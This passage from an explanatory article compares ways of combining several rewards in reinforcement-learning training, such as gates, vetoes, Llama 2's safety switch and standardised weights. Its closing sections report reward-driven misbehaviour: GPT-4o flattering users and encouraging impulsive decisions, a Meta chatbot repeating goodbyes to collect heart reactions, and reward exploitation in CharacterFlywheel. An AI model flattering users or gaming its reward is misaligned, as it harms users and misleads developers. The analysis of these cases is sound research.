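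Yuan and colleagues' method gives more weight to rewards that lag behind the average, fluctuate or stop improving. It achieved the best accuracy but scored about 25 points lower on format and length than the third row, so it changed the priorities as well as helping stalled training progress. It also compares the rewards' average levels, which aren't comparable across separately trained reward models.

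### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues' alternative is a gate. The easier reward $r_k$ counts only if the harder reward $r_l$ reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_k = r_k \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_l \ge t]$$

The last factor is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't.

In the maths test, a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. The AIME results changed a lot:

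| Length weight | Correct, GDPO | Too long, GDPO | Too long, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.7% | 12.3% | 29.2% |
| 0.75 | 56.0% | 31.9% | 38.3% |
| 0.5 | 57.7% | 32.1% | 43.8% |
| 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% | 51.2% |

With GDPO and equal weights, adding the gate raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. By a weighted sum of the two pass rates, the gated model is better only if the length weight is less than about 0.38 times the accuracy weight. The gate therefore gives length a lower priority than the equal weights imply. Liu and colleagues didn't try length weights below 0.25 without the gate, so a weight of 0.1 might have done as well.

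The gate has the most effect on hard problems, where a short answer is unlikely to earn the length reward. Suppose a short answer to a hard problem is correct 5% of the time and a long one 15% of the time. Without the gate, the short answer has the higher expected reward at any length weight above 0.1. With the gate, its expected reward is 0.05 × (1 + weight), so the weight would have to exceed 2. This fits the results on MATH, an easier test, where only 1.4% of the gated GDPO model's answers were too long.

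Liu and colleagues say that weights behave more predictably when the reward is gated. With GRPO, each cut in the weight did increase the share of overlong answers. But with GDPO, the share jumped at the first cut and then barely changed, so a developer still couldn't have used the weight to set the share at, say, 20%.

*HMPO* (2026) multiplies a correctness reward by a length reward and calls the result a strict hierarchy with correctness first. If we treat both rewards as pass or fail, the three approaches compare as follows:

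| Answer | Plain sum | Gated sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the gated sum ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. With the product, a correct answer that exceeds the length budget scores no higher than a wrong one, which isn't what most people mean by putting correctness first.

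### A threshold in place of an exchange rate

When one reward serves only as a gate, the developer needs a threshold for it, not a decision about how many of its points are worth one point of the other reward. The threshold is easy to set for a maths answer, which is right or wrong. *ABot-OCR Technical Report* applies a threshold to a graded score, rewarding correct tables and formulas only when the model has read the page's text accurately enough.

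Thresholds are harder to set on learned rewards. In the wasps' nest example, suppose a response earns its helpfulness score if its harmlessness score is at least 1, and zero otherwise. The balanced answer, B, wins with 3, while the cautious answer gets 1 and the bold one gets 0. Multiplying every helpfulness score by ten doesn't change this ranking. But adding 1 to every harmlessness score means the bold answer meets the threshold, and it wins with 6.

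The helpfulness scores need a meaningful zero too. Subtracting 5 from all of them gives B −2 and the cautious answer −4. The bold answer scores 0 because it fails the gate, and 0 is now the highest score.

### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Meta used a switch in 2023 to handle the conflict between helpfulness and safety. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the training computed each reward:

1. Use the safety score if the developers had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the safety score is below 0.15. Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.
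2. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Convert the chosen one back to an unlimited scale with $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Whiten the result, which here means giving the rewards a standard spread, to keep training stable and the penalty for leaving the reference policy in proportion.

Meta checked the threshold on its labelled safety test set, where 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. These percentages give 0.15 a meaning that a raw reward score lacks.

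The switch still compares safety scores with helpfulness scores, even though it never adds them. An unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 becomes −1.8 in the second step, while a safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 becomes −2.9, so the unsafe response gets the higher reward. Whitening shifts and rescales both numbers together, so it can't change their order.

### Normalizing, gating and vetoing together

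Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) combine several of these methods in an image-generation system. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, they use a Bradley-Terry reward trained on about 5 million human votes, a checklist of what the prompt asked for, and a checklist of things the image should leave out. They standardise each reward and give each one a weight of 1.

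The third reward counts only when a language model has classified the prompt as strict, because someone who asks for an Impressionist country road, for example, may be happy to get flowers as well. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the classifier on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases.

The system also looks for known exploits, such as garbled text that nobody requested, and photographic realism when the user wanted a drawing. Detecting one triggers a veto. If $z$ is the image's standardised preference reward and $v$ is 1 when there is a violation and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

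$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0).$$

A detected violation cancels any above-average preference reward, and avoiding violations earns no extra reward. The detectors therefore need no weight.

Ban and colleagues tested each part by training FLUX.2, an open image model, and having Gemini compare the results with the original model's images.

| Choice | Win rate, first version | Win rate, second version |
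|---|---|---|
| Third reward on every prompt, or only on strict prompts | 60.5% | 64.2% |
| Exploit detectors as an added reward, or as a veto | 52.6% | 63.5% |

The veto did much better than adding the detectors as another reward, but the system without detectors did slightly better still, winning 64.2%. Averaging the parameters of the veto and no-detector models gave 66.0%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little. In blind votes by real users, the averaged model scored 69 points above the original on a chess-style rating, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

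The results are better evidence for gates and vetoes than for equal weights, since Ban and colleagues didn't test any other weights. Every version in the table included standardising, so the table doesn't show how much standardising helped.

### Rewards from users' reactions

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

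This is expected with a weighted sum, where adding a reward usually reduces the influence of the old ones. But OpenAI gives no weights, scales or training curves, so its account doesn't establish that scale was the cause. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, in which case a reward based on that feedback would have encouraged flattery even if perfectly scaled. Agreeableness may also be easier to learn than accuracy. If the main reward slightly favoured agreeable answers too, the sum would have included that preference twice. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

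*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports Meta's figures for a similar reward. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, varied the weight on hearts, and tested each model on at least a million real prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
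|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Increasing the weight here led to more hearts, less helpfulness, and more goodbyes. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The most heavily trained model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. A smaller weight makes these goodbyes rarer, but "bye" still earns extra reward at any positive weight.

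Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high, but they didn't test this. They also found that helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose, even though the two rewards were positively correlated. A positive correlation between two rewards evidently doesn't guarantee that training on one will improve the other. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the experiment is better evidence about how to divide training between goals than about adding two scores for the same response.

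A reward model can also mislead training even when the weights don't conflict. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) follows 15 versions of Meta's social chat models. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9% in live tests. On internal conversations, the reward models gave version 12 a win rate of only 43.7%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a sign that the model is exploiting the reward, a check that works whatever the reward's scale.

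OpenAI could test the explanations for GPT-4o's flattery by repeating the training with several weights on the thumbs signal, with and without the other changes. If flattery appeared only at high weights, the balance between rewards would be the likely cause. If it grew steadily from the smallest weight, as the goodbyes did, the ratings would more likely be the cause.
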